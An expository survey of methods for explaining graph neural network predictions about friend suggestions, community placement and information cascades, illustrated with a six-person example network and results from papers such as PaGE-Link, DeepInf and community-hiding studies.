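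### Paths between two people

Explaining a link prediction also means searching a larger part of the network. If about $m$ edges can affect a prediction about one person, about $2m$ can affect a prediction about two, which multiplies the number of possible subgraphs by about $2^m$. When $m$ is 20, that is a factor of about a million. *PaGE-Link* limits the search to paths between the two people.

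The method first discards people with few ties, repeating this until everyone left has at least $k$ ties to others who remain. It always keeps the two people in the prediction. It then learns a weight for each remaining edge, as GNNExplainer does, but with two aims. Leaving out the distinctions between types of edge, it minimises

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=1\mid A\odot\sigma(M)\big)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{e\in E_{path}}M_e\;+\;\beta\sum_{e\notin E_{path}}M_e$$

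The first term favours edges that preserve the prediction. The other two raise the weights of edges on promising paths and lower the rest. To decide which paths are promising, the method gives an edge from $u$ to $v$ the length

$$-\log\sigma(M_{uv})+\log D_v$$

where $D_v$ is the number of ties $v$ has, and finds the five shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method. It recalculates the paths as the weights change, and finally returns the shortest ones that fit within a limit on the number of edges.

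Suppose every edge has a weight of 0.9. Cara and Dev have three ties each, so the path from Ana through Cara to Dev has length $2\log(3/0.9)$, or 2.4. If Ana and Dev were also both tied to a celebrity with 1,000 ties, Dev would have four. The path through Cara would then have length 2.7 and the path through the celebrity 8.5, so the method would select the path through Cara.

In the tests, a GNN predicted which papers an author would like and which products a user would like. PaGE-Link's edge weights identified the planted paths with an AUC of 0.928 on the paper network, compared with 0.829 for GNNExplainer, and 0.954 on the product network, compared with 0.608. The paper describes this as a gain of 9–35%, but these are differences in AUC points. The comparison favours PaGE-Link because the researchers created the links to be predicted wherever there was a short path without high-degree nodes,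 which is the kind of path the method looks for.

A human study compared PaGE-Link's explanations of 100 predicted links with those from two other methods. Respondents chose the explanation that best showed why the model had predicted each link, and they chose PaGE-Link's in 78.79% of the 340 responses. They were researchers, engineers and graduate students, some with no background in GNNs. They could judge whether an explanation was clear and convincing, but the survey gave them no way to check whether it matched what the model had done. In one case, the model recommended a paper to the computer scientist Vipin Kumar, and PaGE-Link's main path connected him to the paper through one of his co-authors, who had written it. The other methods returned edges that were harder to interpret.

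A path explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In the running and chess example, every path from Ana to Dev goes through the tie between Cara and Dev, so any path explanation has to include that tie, even though deleting it doesn't change the score.

Explanations that include only short paths may leave out little useful information. *A Theoretical Perspective on Link Prediction Heuristics* (2026) hid 10% of the edges in real networks and tried to recover them with simple scores based on paths. Including longer paths did not improve the predictions significantly. A GNN, however, might use distant parts of the network differently from these simple scores.

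### When ties have types

A knowledge graph records facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Cara, mother of, Dev". A link predictor for such a graph has to predict the type of relation as well as whether a link exists, and the types matter to the explanation. If Ana is Cara's sister and Cara is Dev's mother, then Ana is Dev's aunt. If Cara is Dev's landlord instead, the path from Ana to Dev has the same shape but doesn't imply that Ana is Dev's aunt.

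*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical system that uses 7.1 million triples to predict undiscovered relations between genes, drugs and diseases. Its explainer lists paths between the two entities, typically two to four steps long in the laboratory study, and scores each path for sufficiency and necessity.

These scores are meant to show how the prediction would change if the predictor had been trained on a different graph. Retraining it for every path would take too long, so Besold and colleagues train a smaller GNN to reproduce the predictor's scores and test the paths on the smaller model. The explanations are therefore faithful to the predictor only to the extent that the smaller GNN matches it. They also cover only part of the evidence, because the predictor uses sentences from publications as well as the graph, and the paths contain only facts from the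 graph.

Laboratory experiments confirmed two of the three predictions they tested. This is good evidence for the predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor relied on the paths. Biologists may still find the paths useful for judging which predictions to test.

### Changing an attribute or adding a tie

Paths and ties don't tell Ana what part her age played. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025) address questions of this kind in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*. Their method divides an attribute's range into intervals. For people in each interval, it sets the attribute to the lower end and then to the upper end, and records how the model's score changes with a sample of possible partners. Adding up the average changes gives a curve:

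$$\hat g(x)=\sum_{h\,\le\,h(x)}\frac{1}{k\,m_h}\sum_{u}\sum_{v\in h}\big[f(v_{z_h},u)-f(v_{z_{h-1}},u)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, $z_{h-1}$ and $z_h$ are the ends of interval $h$, $m_h$ is the number of people $v$ in it, and $k$ is the number of partners $u$. If moving from age 20 to 30 raises the score by 0.05 on average, and moving from 30 to 40 lowers it by 0.02, the curve goes from 0 to 0.05 and then to 0.03.

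If the method changes many people's ages at once, those people affect one another's representations through message passing. Changing one person's age at a time avoids this but is slow. Kaczyńska and colleagues tried both. On artificial data, the faster version's error grew with the number of people changed. On real data, its curves varied more from run to run, but their average was usually close to that of the slower version.

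The two real datasets were a citation network of AI papers and a map of blood vessels in a mouse brain. For the blood vessels, two models had similar AUCs, 0.88 and 0.89, but the predicted probability of a link rose with a point's vertical position in one model and fell in the other. An explanation of either model would be a poor guide to the brain's anatomy, although each curve could describe its own model accurately.

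Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form links, can also hide an attribute's effect when the method averages over partners. Suppose a model favours pairs of similar age, and half of the possible partners are 25 and half are 45. Raising Ana's age from 25 to 45 lowers her score with the 25-year-olds and raises it by the same amount with the 45-year-olds. The average change is zero, even though age strongly affects the score of every pair. Separate curves for younger and older partners would reveal the effect. The method also handles only continuous attributes, so it can't be applied to home town.

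Ana might also ask which new ties would change a prediction. Plausible ones are hard to choose because there are so many possibilities. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a link predictor to choose them. The method weakens the original prediction by deleting edges from the subgraph that supports it, then adds edges that the link predictor scores as likely for the desired class.

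The method explains predictions about whole graphs, such as whether a molecule can enter the brain. On a dataset for that task, it found a counterfactual for about 80% of the graphs, with three edits on average. A competing method, D4Explainer, succeeded for 90% but needed more than ten edits. Villia and colleagues did not test the approach on predicted links. Using it for links would raise a new problem if the same model both predicted the link and proposed the edits, because the explanation would then be limited to ties that the model already rated as likely.

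Another option is to restrict the edits to the user's own actions. *PaGE-Link* describes an earlier method for product recommendations, PRINCE, which looks for a minimal set of the user's actions that accounts for a recommendation. For friend suggestions, a similar rule would allow an explanation that mentions Ana's tie to Cara but rule out one that requires her to imagine that Cara and Dev had never met.

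### Is "you have a friend in common" a true explanation?

If a platform ranks suggestions by counting shared friends, an explanation that cites shared friends accurately describes its model. Such scores are easy to understand, but *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang and Chen, 2018) points out that each one makes a strong assumption about when people form ties and works badly where that assumption fails. This is one reason to use a GNN, but a standard GNN may not count shared friends at all.

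Liang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* that graph neural networks (GNNs) have trouble counting the friends two people share because they average the representations of each person's friends. The average doesn't show how many friends a person has, or how many of them are also friends with someone else. The decoder can't recover the number of shared friends because it receives only the final representations of the two people.

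Symmetry makes the problem worse when people have no attributes. In the six-person network, Ana, Ben, Eli and Fay occupy equivalent positions, so a plain GNN gives them identical representations. It must then score a link between Ana and Ben, who both know Cara, the same as a link between Ana and Eli, who have no friend in common.

Liang and colleagues tested their argument by comparing a GNN that used node attributes with a model that used only simple scores, such as the number of common neighbours. The simple scores did better on all four benchmark networks, and combining them with the GNN gave the best results on two. This suggests that the GNN had missed something useful, but it doesn't prove that the missing information was the number of common neighbours, because the best models on those two networks also used the length of the shortest path between the nodes.

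Giving the GNN more information about the pair may help. Zhang and Chen's method extracts the subgraph around each pair and trains a GNN on it. Methods of this type usually label each node with its distance from both members of the pair, so common friends get a distinctive label. Liang and colleagues object that averaging these labels can lose information too. For instance, the distances 10, 3, 2 and 1 have an average of 4, and so do 4, 6, 4, 3 and 3. They accept that a real GNN has more complicated layers, which may preserve part of the information.

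*Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction* (Dong, Guo and Chawla, 2023) shows that a GNN can count shared friends if each person starts with a distinctive label. Suppose each of the six people has a list of six numbers, with a 1 in their own place and 0 elsewhere. If the encoder adds up the lists of each person's friends, Ana's representation has 1s for Ben and Cara, and Dev's has 1s for Cara, Eli and Fay. Only Cara's place has a 1 in both, so the inner product is 1, which is the number of friends Ana and Dev share.

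If the encoder averages instead of adding, the inner product is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13$, or 1/6. Two people with three and four friends, two of them in common, also score 2/12, or 1/6. The score now depends on both the number of shared friends and how many friends each person has, so "you have a friend in common" is only part of the reason.

A list with one place per user is impractical for a large platform, so Dong and colleagues use shorter lists of random numbers, which overlap very little. The resulting count is right on average but noisy. For lists of length $F$ with entries of $\pm1/\sqrt F$, its variance is

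$$\frac{1}{F}\big(d_ud_v+c^2-2c\big)$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two people's numbers of friends and $c$ is the number they share. With $F=1000$, the standard deviation for Ana and Dev is 0.07, so the estimate is good. For two users with 1,000 friends each and ten in common, it is about 32, three times the number being estimated. Dong and colleagues reduce the noise by reserving exact places for the people with the most ties.

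They also trained two standard GNNs with random inputs to predict the number of common neighbours in eight networks. The GNNs did better than always guessing the average, but much worse than Zhang and Chen's method. Standard GNNs can therefore learn something about shared friends when nodes have distinctive inputs. VK's model has such an input, an identity number for each user. Liang and colleagues found that learned representations of individual nodes help most in dense networks, and suggest that these representations let the model remember who is connected to whom. A model's general design therefore doesn't settle whether that particular model uses shared friends.

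An engineer can test whether the mutual friend affects the score by replacing Dev's tie to Cara with a tie to someone who has similar attributes and a similar set of friends but doesn't know Ana. Dev then has the same number and kind of friends as before, but none in common with Ana. In the running and chess example, the score would stay at 2. The platform could still truthfully tell Ana that she and Dev both know Cara, but not that this is why it suggested him.

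## Why does an algorithm place a person in a community?

A platform usually has no list of the true communities, so it can seldom check a person's placement the way it checks a predicted friendship, by waiting to see whether the two people become friends. An explanation of the placement can therefore only cover why a particular algorithm, with its own definition of a community, put the person there. Many of these algorithms also make random choices, so a person's community can change from one run to the next. And because an algorithm divides the whole network at once, each person's placement depends on everyone else's.

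### Scoring a division of the network

Modularity is a widely used criterion for choosing among divisions. It compares the ties inside each group with the number expected if people kept their number of ties but formed them at random:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of ties in the network, $L_c$ is the number of ties inside group $c$, and $D_c$ is the sum of its members' tie counts. In the six-person network, each triangle has three ties inside and a $D_c$ of 7, so the division into two triangles scores $2\times(3/7-1/4)$, or 0.357.

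| Division | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara / Dev, Eli, Fay | 0.357 |
| Ana, Ben / Cara / Dev, Eli, Fay | 0.194 |
| Ana, Ben / Cara, Dev, Eli, Fay | 0.122 |
| All six together | 0 |

The two triangles have the highest score of all 203 possible divisions. One explanation of why Cara stays with Ana and Ben is that moving her to Dev's group would lower the score by 0.235. This change has two parts:

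$$\Delta Q=\frac{k_B-k_A}{m}-\frac{k\,(D_B-D_A)}{2m^2}=\frac{1-2}{7}-\frac{3\times(7-4)}{98}$$

Cara has $k=3$ ties, with $k_A=2$ to her own group and $k_B=1$ to Dev's. $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the total ties of the other people in each group. Moving her to Dev's group would lower the score by 0.143 because she knows fewer people there than in her own group, and by another 0.092 because people there have more ties, so knowing one of them counts for less.

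This explanation covers only one move, with everyone else's group held fixed. Suppose 18 more ties form among strangers who know none of the six. The network now has 25 ties, and merging the two triangles raises the score by $1/25-49/1250=0.0008$. Cara would then belong with Dev because of friendships between people she has never met. Moving her alone would still lower the score, so the original explanation would still hold for the two triangles even though they were no longer the best division.

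Finding the best division is too slow for large networks, so algorithms approximate it. The Louvain algorithm moves people between groups until no move raises the score, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. It usually visits people in random order, so its results can differ between runs.

### Who is hard to place?

Sadler, Greene and Archambault (2022), in *Towards explainable community finding*, looked for features that distinguish people whose group stays the same from people who switch groups. They studied the Louvain, Infomap and label propagation algorithms. Infomap chooses the groups that give the shortest description of a random walk through the network. Label propagation starts everyone with a different label and repeatedly gives each person the label most common among their neighbours.

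They generated 360 artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, with three levels of mixing between communities, and ran each algorithm 1,000 times on each network. For every pair of people they recorded $C_{ij}$, the share of runs that put $i$ and $j$ together. A person's instability is then

$$E_i=-\frac1N\sum_j C_{ij}\log_2 C_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and pairs that are never together add nothing. If Cara joined Ana's group in 80% of runs and Dev's in 20%, and nobody else moved, she would score 0.32 and Ana 0.04. A clustering step split the scores into "easy" and "hard", and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, learned to predict the label from 14 features. To measure a feature's importance, the researchers shuffled its values and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

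They had expected the important features to depend on the algorithm, but the same four stood out for all three:

- the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a person's friends who know one another
- triangle participation, the share of the group with whom the person has a common neighbour in the group
- expansion, the number of ties leaving the group divided by the group's size
- eigenvector centrality, which is high for people whose contacts are themselves central

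Cara fits the pattern. She has a tie outside the group, and only two of her three friends know each other, whereas Ana's two friends know each other.

In a second experiment, a model predicted whether two people would be in the same community. The best features were two measures of how much their friends overlap. Four people are friends with Ana or Cara, and one of them is friends with both, so the overlap is 1/4. Cara and Dev are friends but have no friends in common, so their overlap is 0. When communities were more mixed, another useful feature was whether the shortest path between two people included a tie that many other shortest paths use, such as the one between Cara and Dev.

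These results are better at explaining why a placement is uncertain than why a person is in one group rather than another. Expansion and triangle participation are also calculated from the algorithm's own groups, so they partly restate its output. To balance the training data, Sadler and colleagues compared the hard cases with only the easiest ones, so the features may be less useful for people in between. All the networks came from one generator, and the agreement between algorithms may not hold for real friendships.

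### Communities with a description

A marketing analyst may want to know what the members of a group have in common. Looking for shared attributes after the algorithm has finished is risky, because an attribute can be common in a group without having influenced who is in it. Pool, Bonchi and van Leeuwen (2014), in *Description-driven Community Detection*, avoid this problem by searching for groups and their descriptions together.

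The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it adds and removes people to improve a score that counts two kinds of error, ties missing inside the group and ties leading out of it. The group of Ana, Ben and Cara has one error, the tie to Dev. Second, the algorithm looks for a short description of the members. If the description doesn't fit them exactly, the algorithm changes the membership to match it and returns to the first step. Descriptions can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and one of the paper's examples is "30 to 35, east coast, Starbucks fans". People can belong to several groups, and an analyst can start the search from a description or a list of people.

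Suppose Ana and Ben cycle and Cara doesn't. The description "cyclists" would remove Cara from the group, even though both her friends there would stay. "Cyclists, or people who work at the library" might keep her. The final description is accurate because the algorithm has adjusted the group to fit it, so it explains the adjusted group rather than the one that the ties alone would have produced. Descriptions that use "or" can fit almost any set of people by listing exceptions, so the method favours short ones. Pool and colleagues tested it on data from Delicious, Flickr and LastFM and report that it found cohesive groups with concise descriptions.

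### Models with readable parameters

A stochastic block model assumes that the chance of a tie between two people depends only on their groups. Gupta, Gururaj K and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping SBMs with RBMs*, add a weight $W_{j\ell}$ for each attribute $j$ and group $\ell$. Before the model considers any ties, a person with attributes $y$ belongs to group $\ell$ with probability

$$P(\ell\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j y_jW_{j\ell}+v_\ell\Big)$$

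where $v_\ell$ reflects how common the group is. The model then combines this with the ties.

If everyone else's group is known, the reasons for Cara's placement can be multiplied together. Suppose two people have a tie with probability 0.8 if they share a group and 0.1 if they don't. Her ties to Ana and Ben each favour their group by 8 to 1, and her tie to Dev favours his by the same factor. Her lack of a tie to Eli favours Ana's group by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, and so does her lack of a tie to Fay. Together,

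$$8\times8\times\tfrac18\times4.5\times4.5=162$$

so the ties favour Ana's group by 162 to 1. If Cara runs, and the weight for running is 2 higher in Dev's group, the odds fall by a factor of $e^2$ to about 22 to 1. This account includes the ties she doesn't have, which a list of her friends would omit. Like the modularity explanation, it takes the other placements as given.

Gupta and colleagues applied the model to 1,497 philosophers connected by links between their Wikipedia pages. Judging by their members and heavily weighted attributes, one of the 20 groups appeared to concern Asian Buddhism and another political liberalism. A version that allows people to belong partly to several groups divided 71 lawyers at a firm into one group of mostly partners, one of mostly associates, and a third of well-connected people who linked the other two. These labels are the researchers' interpretations,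 but the weights that support them are part of the model.

The block model was readable and about as accurate as the best neural network in the comparison. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well two divisions of a network agree, from 0 to 1. Measured against the known topics of papers in two citation networks, the block model had an NMI of 0.521 on Cora and 0.412 on Citeseer, compared with 0.528 and 0.397 for the neural network.

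Nakis, Kosma and colleagues (2026), in *Archetypal Graph Generative Models*, describe people as mixtures of extreme profiles, or archetypes, with one archetype for each community. Their model, GraphHull, gives each person a position $z_i$, and the log-odds of a tie are

$$\eta_{ij}=s\,z_i^\top z_j+g_i+g_j$$

where $s$ is a scale and $g_i$ allows for people who have many ties. With the usual setting, everyone in a community is at least 55% that community's archetype. As long as the minimum is above half, communities can't overlap, so each position belongs to only one of them.

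GraphHull had the highest NMI on three of four networks with known labels and beat a GNN trained to maximise modularity on all four, for example by 0.757 to 0.714 on a network of political retweets. But on a network of physicists, link prediction kept improving when the researchers relaxed the rule enough for communities to overlap. Some people may belong to more than one group, and a model that assigns each person to only one loses that information.

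GraphHull explains why two people are tied more clearly than why a person is placed in a community. Cara's position accounts for her ties, but the model found that position by fitting those same ties. Knowing that she is 70% one archetype doesn't show which friendships led the model to place her there. The fit also depends on its starting point, though Nakis and colleagues report stable results when they choose that point by a fixed rule.

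### People who bridge groups

Another common approach is to compute a network embedding, which gives each person a position, and then group people whose positions are close together. The embedding method DeepWalk, for example, simulates random walks along the ties and gives nearby positions to people who appear near each other in the walks.

Park and Neville (2023), in *Generating Post-hoc Explanations for Skip-gram-based Node Embeddings by Identifying Important Nodes*, measure a person's influence on the whole embedding. They remove the person's ties to other clusters, add self-ties so that everyone's total number of ties stays the same, and see how much the distances between people's positions change. They prove that for an embedding closely related to spectral clustering, the most influential person is the one with the most ties to other clusters. A similar result holds for DeepWalk on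 a transformed version of the network. In the six-person network, Cara and Dev each have one tie to another cluster, and nobody else has any.

This result is less surprising given the definition. The test removes only ties between clusters, so a person with no such ties must score zero, however important they are within their own group. The paper also proposes a faster method based on gradients. In tests on five real networks, the people this method ranked highest had more effect on predictions than those chosen by other methods. Such a ranking can help an analyst see who connects two political camps, but it doesn't explain why Ana was placed in one of them.

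### Which ties keep a person in a group?

A counterfactual explanation addresses Ana's question more directly, and the closest work comes from research on privacy. In *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2023) want to help people avoid being identified with a group, such as a political or religious one. Their system would tell a user which accounts to unfollow to leave a community. Finding those accounts is much the same problem as finding the ties that put the user there.

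Let $C$ be the original community of person $u$ and $C'$ the one they belong to after the changes. The method looks for at most $\beta$ changes to $u$'s ties such that

$$\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}\le\tau,\qquad X=C\setminus\{u\},\quad Y=C'\setminus\{u\}$$

The left side is 1 if the two groups are the same and 0 if the person is the only member they share. The method also penalises changes to the network and to other people's communities. It may remove ties inside the community or add ties outside it. A reinforcement learning agent, trained by trial and error, chooses which ties to change.

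Under modularity, the smallest solution for Cara is to drop her ties to both Ana and Ben. If she drops only her tie to Ana, staying in a community with Ana and Ben still scores 0.319, compared with 0.208 for joining Dev.

The threshold $\tau$ affects what counts as leaving. If the two triangles merged, Cara would still be with Ana and Ben, but the similarity would be 4/7, or 0.57. That would count as success at $\tau = 0.8$ but not at $\tau = 0.5$. When Bernini and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.8 with the same budget, success on a network of 112 nodes rose from 62% to 90%.

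*Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization* (Silvestri, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agent with a gradient-based search. The search allows any change to the person's own ties, reruns the community algorithm after each change and stops once the person has left the community. The table below gives the success rates with $\tau=0.5$ on a Facebook network of 6,386 people, who have 68 friends on average. "Greedy" is the modularity algorithm that the methods used when choosing the changes, and the Louvain rows show whether the changes also worked on an algorithm they had not used.

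| Method and algorithm tested | 17 changes allowed | 34 changes | 68 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, greedy | 47.0% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| Gradient search, Louvain | 24.7% | 25.3% | 41.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, greedy | 23.5% | 34.2% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, Louvain | 26.3% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| Random changes, greedy | 5.7% | 9.6% | 29.5% |
| Random changes, Louvain | 14.7% | 21.3% | 32.7% |

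When the gradient search succeeded with a budget of 34 changes, it used 17.4 on average. That is efficient for hiding but long for an explanation. The search failed for almost a third of people, who are left with no explanation.

Hiding a person's group and explaining it differ in other ways. Someone who wants to hide may benefit from befriending strangers, but telling a user that they don't know 17 particular people explains little about why they are in a group. A hiding method changes only the user's own ties, although other people's ties can also determine the user's group. The gradient search favours changes involving well-connected people, and it doesn't check afterwards whether each change was necessary. The changes it returns worked together, but an explainer would still need to undo them one at a time to remove the unnecessary ones.

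Hiding should also work on whatever algorithm the platform uses, whereas an explanation only has to fit the algorithm that placed the person. With 34 changes, the gradient search did little better than random changes when tested on Louvain instead of the original algorithm. Silvestri and colleagues suspect that the search fits the original algorithm too closely. Stopping at the first success probably contributes, because it leaves the person only just outside the community. For the same reason, a minimal counterfactual that explains one algorithm well may be a poor guide to another.

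### Should an explanation survive a rerun?

If Cara asks why she received an advert aimed at Ana's group, the explanation only has to cover her placement in the run the platform used. An analyst who says the algorithm generally groups her with Ana should report the share of runs in which it does. To claim that Ana, Ben and Cara are a real social group, the analyst should also show that other reasonable algorithms group them together.

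Running an algorithm again on the same network can place some people in different communities. In Sadler and colleagues' networks, between 9% and 25% of people were hard to place, and the share was higher where communities were more mixed. These shares are a rough guide, because the procedure always labels some people as hard to place, however stable the results. Random changes to ties may have succeeded more often under Louvain partly because Louvain can give a different result even when no ties change. Neither study of hiding compares its methods with rerunning the algorithm on the unchanged network, so some of the apparent counterfactuals may be due to chance.

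Different algorithms can divide the same network very differently. On the Facebook network, the greedy algorithm and Louvain, both designed to maximise modularity, found 29 and 19 communities. WalkTrap, which uses random walks, found 357. An explanation of a person's placement will therefore often concern a far smaller group under WalkTrap than under Louvain, and both explanations can be correct.

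GNNs that find communities raise the same problem, and there is less work on explaining them. Nakis and colleagues note that most explainable graph methods target node classification. A GNN usually gives each person a probability for every group, then assigns them to the most likely one. An explainer such as GNNExplainer could in principle search for the ties behind Cara's probability of being in Ana's group. The probability is also informative, since 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same assignment. But the GNN typically learns its weights from the same network it divides, so fixed-model and retrained-model explanations can again differ.

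The training objective also affects which community a person is placed in. *Bounded Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that a GNN trained only to maximise modularity consistently produced fewer communities than the number specified. Researchers often add terms to the objective to influence that number. If such a term splits a large group in two, separating Cara from Dev, they are in different communities partly because the developer asked for more communities. An explanation that only lists their friends would omit this reason.

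## Why does a model predict that something will spread or that one person will influence another?

Models of spreading and influence predict what people will do next, whereas community detection describes the ties they already have. Explanations of these predictions sound causal, such as "the post spread because Ben shared it" or "Ana bought a ticket because Ben did." Whether they are causal depends on where the model's numbers came from.

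### An exact explanation

In the independent cascade model, everyone who receives a message gets one chance to pass it along each of their ties, and each tie works with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.5 throughout the six-person network, and Ana starts with a message. It reaches Cara directly with probability 0.5. The route through Ben needs two ties to work, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Cara misses the message only if both routes fail:

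$$P(\text{Cara})=1-(1-0.5)(1-0.25)=0.625$$

Deleting one tie at a time shows how much each matters.

| Tie deleted | Routes left to Cara | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct, and through Ben | 0.625 | – |
| Ana–Cara | Through Ben | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Ana–Ben | Direct | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Ben–Cara | Direct | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Cara–Dev | Direct, and through Ben | 0.625 | 0 |

Ana's direct attempt comes first, so if Cara receives the message, there is an 80% chance (0.5/0.625) that Ana gave it to her and a 20% chance that Ben did. But the route through Ben would have worked anyway in 40% of these cases (0.25/0.625), so there is only a 60% chance that Cara would have missed the message without her tie to Ana.

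These answers are exact for the model. They are also true of the people if one friend's message really has a 0.5 chance of reaching another, but in practice someone has to estimate that chance from records of who shared what, and after whom.

### Predicting how far a post will spread

Most models that predict the size of a cascade learn from such records. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, divide them into models with hand-built features, statistical models of event timing, and deep learning models.

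A linear model with hand-built features, such as the number of early reshares, has one weight per feature, and those weights explain its predictions. Hawkes processes are statistical models in which each reshare temporarily raises the rate of further reshares. Suppose each share adds four reshares an hour at first, and this effect halves every hour. If Ana posts at noon and Ben reshares at one, then at two o'clock Ana's post contributes one reshare an hour and Ben's contributes two, so Ben accounts for two-thirds of the rate. *AutoCas* acknowledges that such models are interpretable but argues that their assumptions are too strong for real applications.

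DeepHawkes also models influence as fading over time, but it uses learned representations of users and of the paths a post takes. An analyst can still see how quickly a reshare loses its effect, but not why one user's reshare counts for more than another's. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, compared DeepHawkes with simpler and newer models, including their own, TFM4POP. The table gives the squared error on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The models made their predictions from the first hour of each Twitter cascade and the first half hour of each Weibo cascade.

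| Model | What a user can read from it | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hand-built features | A weight for each feature | 1.64 | 5.32 |
| Neural network, hand-built features | The features, but not how they combine | 1.45 | 3.90 |
| DeepHawkes | How fast a reshare's effect fades | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| AutoCas | Very little | 1.46 | 3.45 |
| TFM4POP | The features, but not how they combine | 1.24 | 2.75 |

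The readable linear model was as accurate as DeepHawkes on Twitter, but a good deal less accurate than the best recent model, especially on Weibo.

Using a language model to predict how far something will spread doesn't make the reasons for the prediction available in words. AutoCas turns each stage of a cascade into a list of numbers that describe where the participants sit in the cascade and in the wider network. It then feeds these lists to a language model, whose weights stay fixed, to forecast the cascade's size.

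In TFM4POP, a language model writes a rationale that assesses the poster's influence, the content, the posting time and the early resharers. This rationale is one of the inputs to the forecast, although it reads like an explanation. On the Weibo data, TFM4POP compresses it to four numbers and combines them with dozens of others in a network that compares each cascade with earlier ones. Replacing the rationale with the original post raised the error only from 2.66 to 2.72. The forecasts therefore barely depended on the rationale, and a platform that showed it to users as the reason for a forecast would mislead them.

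Researchers more often explain these models by removing one kind of data and measuring the loss of accuracy. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a GNN that forecasts how discussions will develop from their first minutes or hours. On two Reddit communities, removing the timing of replies raised the error for a discussion's final size by 18.7% and for the number of participants by 21.0%. Removing the text most affected predictions of the number of likes, raising the error by 16.5%. The reply structure mainly helped predict the discussion's shape, and images helped least.

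Such results measure how much a kind of data helps prediction on average, so they can't explain the forecast for one post. They also don't show what causes a discussion to grow. Fast early replies are a good sign that a discussion will grow, perhaps because the topic is popular or the author has many followers. If so, asking friends to reply quickly would raise the forecast without making the discussion much larger.

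### Predicting whether one person will act

Other models predict whether a particular person will join in. *DeepInf* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) trained an early neural one to estimate the chance that someone will act, given which people near them have already done so. For each person, the model samples a network of 50 people and runs a GNN over it. It had a higher AUC than logistic regression on hand-built features for all four actions studied: citing a paper (0.718 vs. 0.656), voting for a story on the news site Digg (0.907 vs. 0.847), retweeting posts about the Higgs boson (0.802 vs. 0.781), and reposting on Weibo (0.827 vs. 0.771).

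Some of those hand-built features correspond to ideas about how influence works, such as the number of separate groups that a person's active friends form. If Ben and Cara both act, they count as one group for Ana because they know each other, whereas two strangers would count as two. A weight on this feature is easy to interpret. DeepInf has to learn such patterns from data, so Qiu and colleagues looked for an explanation in its attention weights.

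Attention lets a GNN weight neighbours unequally. DeepInf computes the weight of neighbour $j$ for person $i$ as

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(p^\top Wh_i+q^\top Wh_j\big)$$

where $h$ is a person's representation, and $W$, $p$ and $q$ are learned. LeakyReLU is a function that always increases with its input. For a given person $i$, the term with $p$ is the same for every neighbour, so only $q^\top Wh_j$ affects the order. Qiu and colleagues point out the consequence: if Ben gets more weight than Cara when the model scores Ana, he also gets more weight than Cara for everyone else in the sampled network who is tied to both. A ranking by attention therefore can't show that Cara matters more to Ana in particular.

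DeepInf also has eight sets of attention weights, or heads, in each of its first two layers, and each head has its own ranking. In four cases from Digg, one head concentrated on the person being scored, another on people who had voted and a third on people who had not. Qiu and colleagues chose these three heads as representative. An explanation based on only one head would depend on which head was chosen.

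A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution either. Suppose one attention head gives Ben a weight of 0.9 and Cara 0.1, and the values they pass on are 0 and 5. The total is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, all of it from Cara. If we delete Ben, Cara's weight rises to 1 and the total to 5, so Ben was lowering the total despite having most of the attention. Attention weights accurately describe one step of the calculation, but to count as an explanation of the prediction, they need to pass the same tests of keeping and removing people as any other scores.

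### Which words make a thread look like a rumour?

For models that use the text of posts, identifying an important reply may not be enough, because any of its words could be what makes it important. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) traces predictions back to individual words. The models it explains classify a post using the whole thread, with posts as nodes and replies as edges. Each node's attributes are the average of the numerical representations of the words in its post.

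Their method, CT-LRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score for a class and passes it back through the layers. Each unit $k$ divides its relevance $r_k$ among its inputs according to how much they contributed:

$$r_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\epsilon+\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,r_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two words contribute 3 and 1 to a post's representation, they receive about three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance. A word's score is the sum of its relevance over all the dimensions of its representation.

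CT-LRP repeats this for every class, because a word such as "police" might support both "true rumour" and "false rumour". When a word supports both the predicted class and another class, the method removes the word and reruns the model. It keeps the word in the explanation only if removing it lowers the predicted class's score more than the other's.

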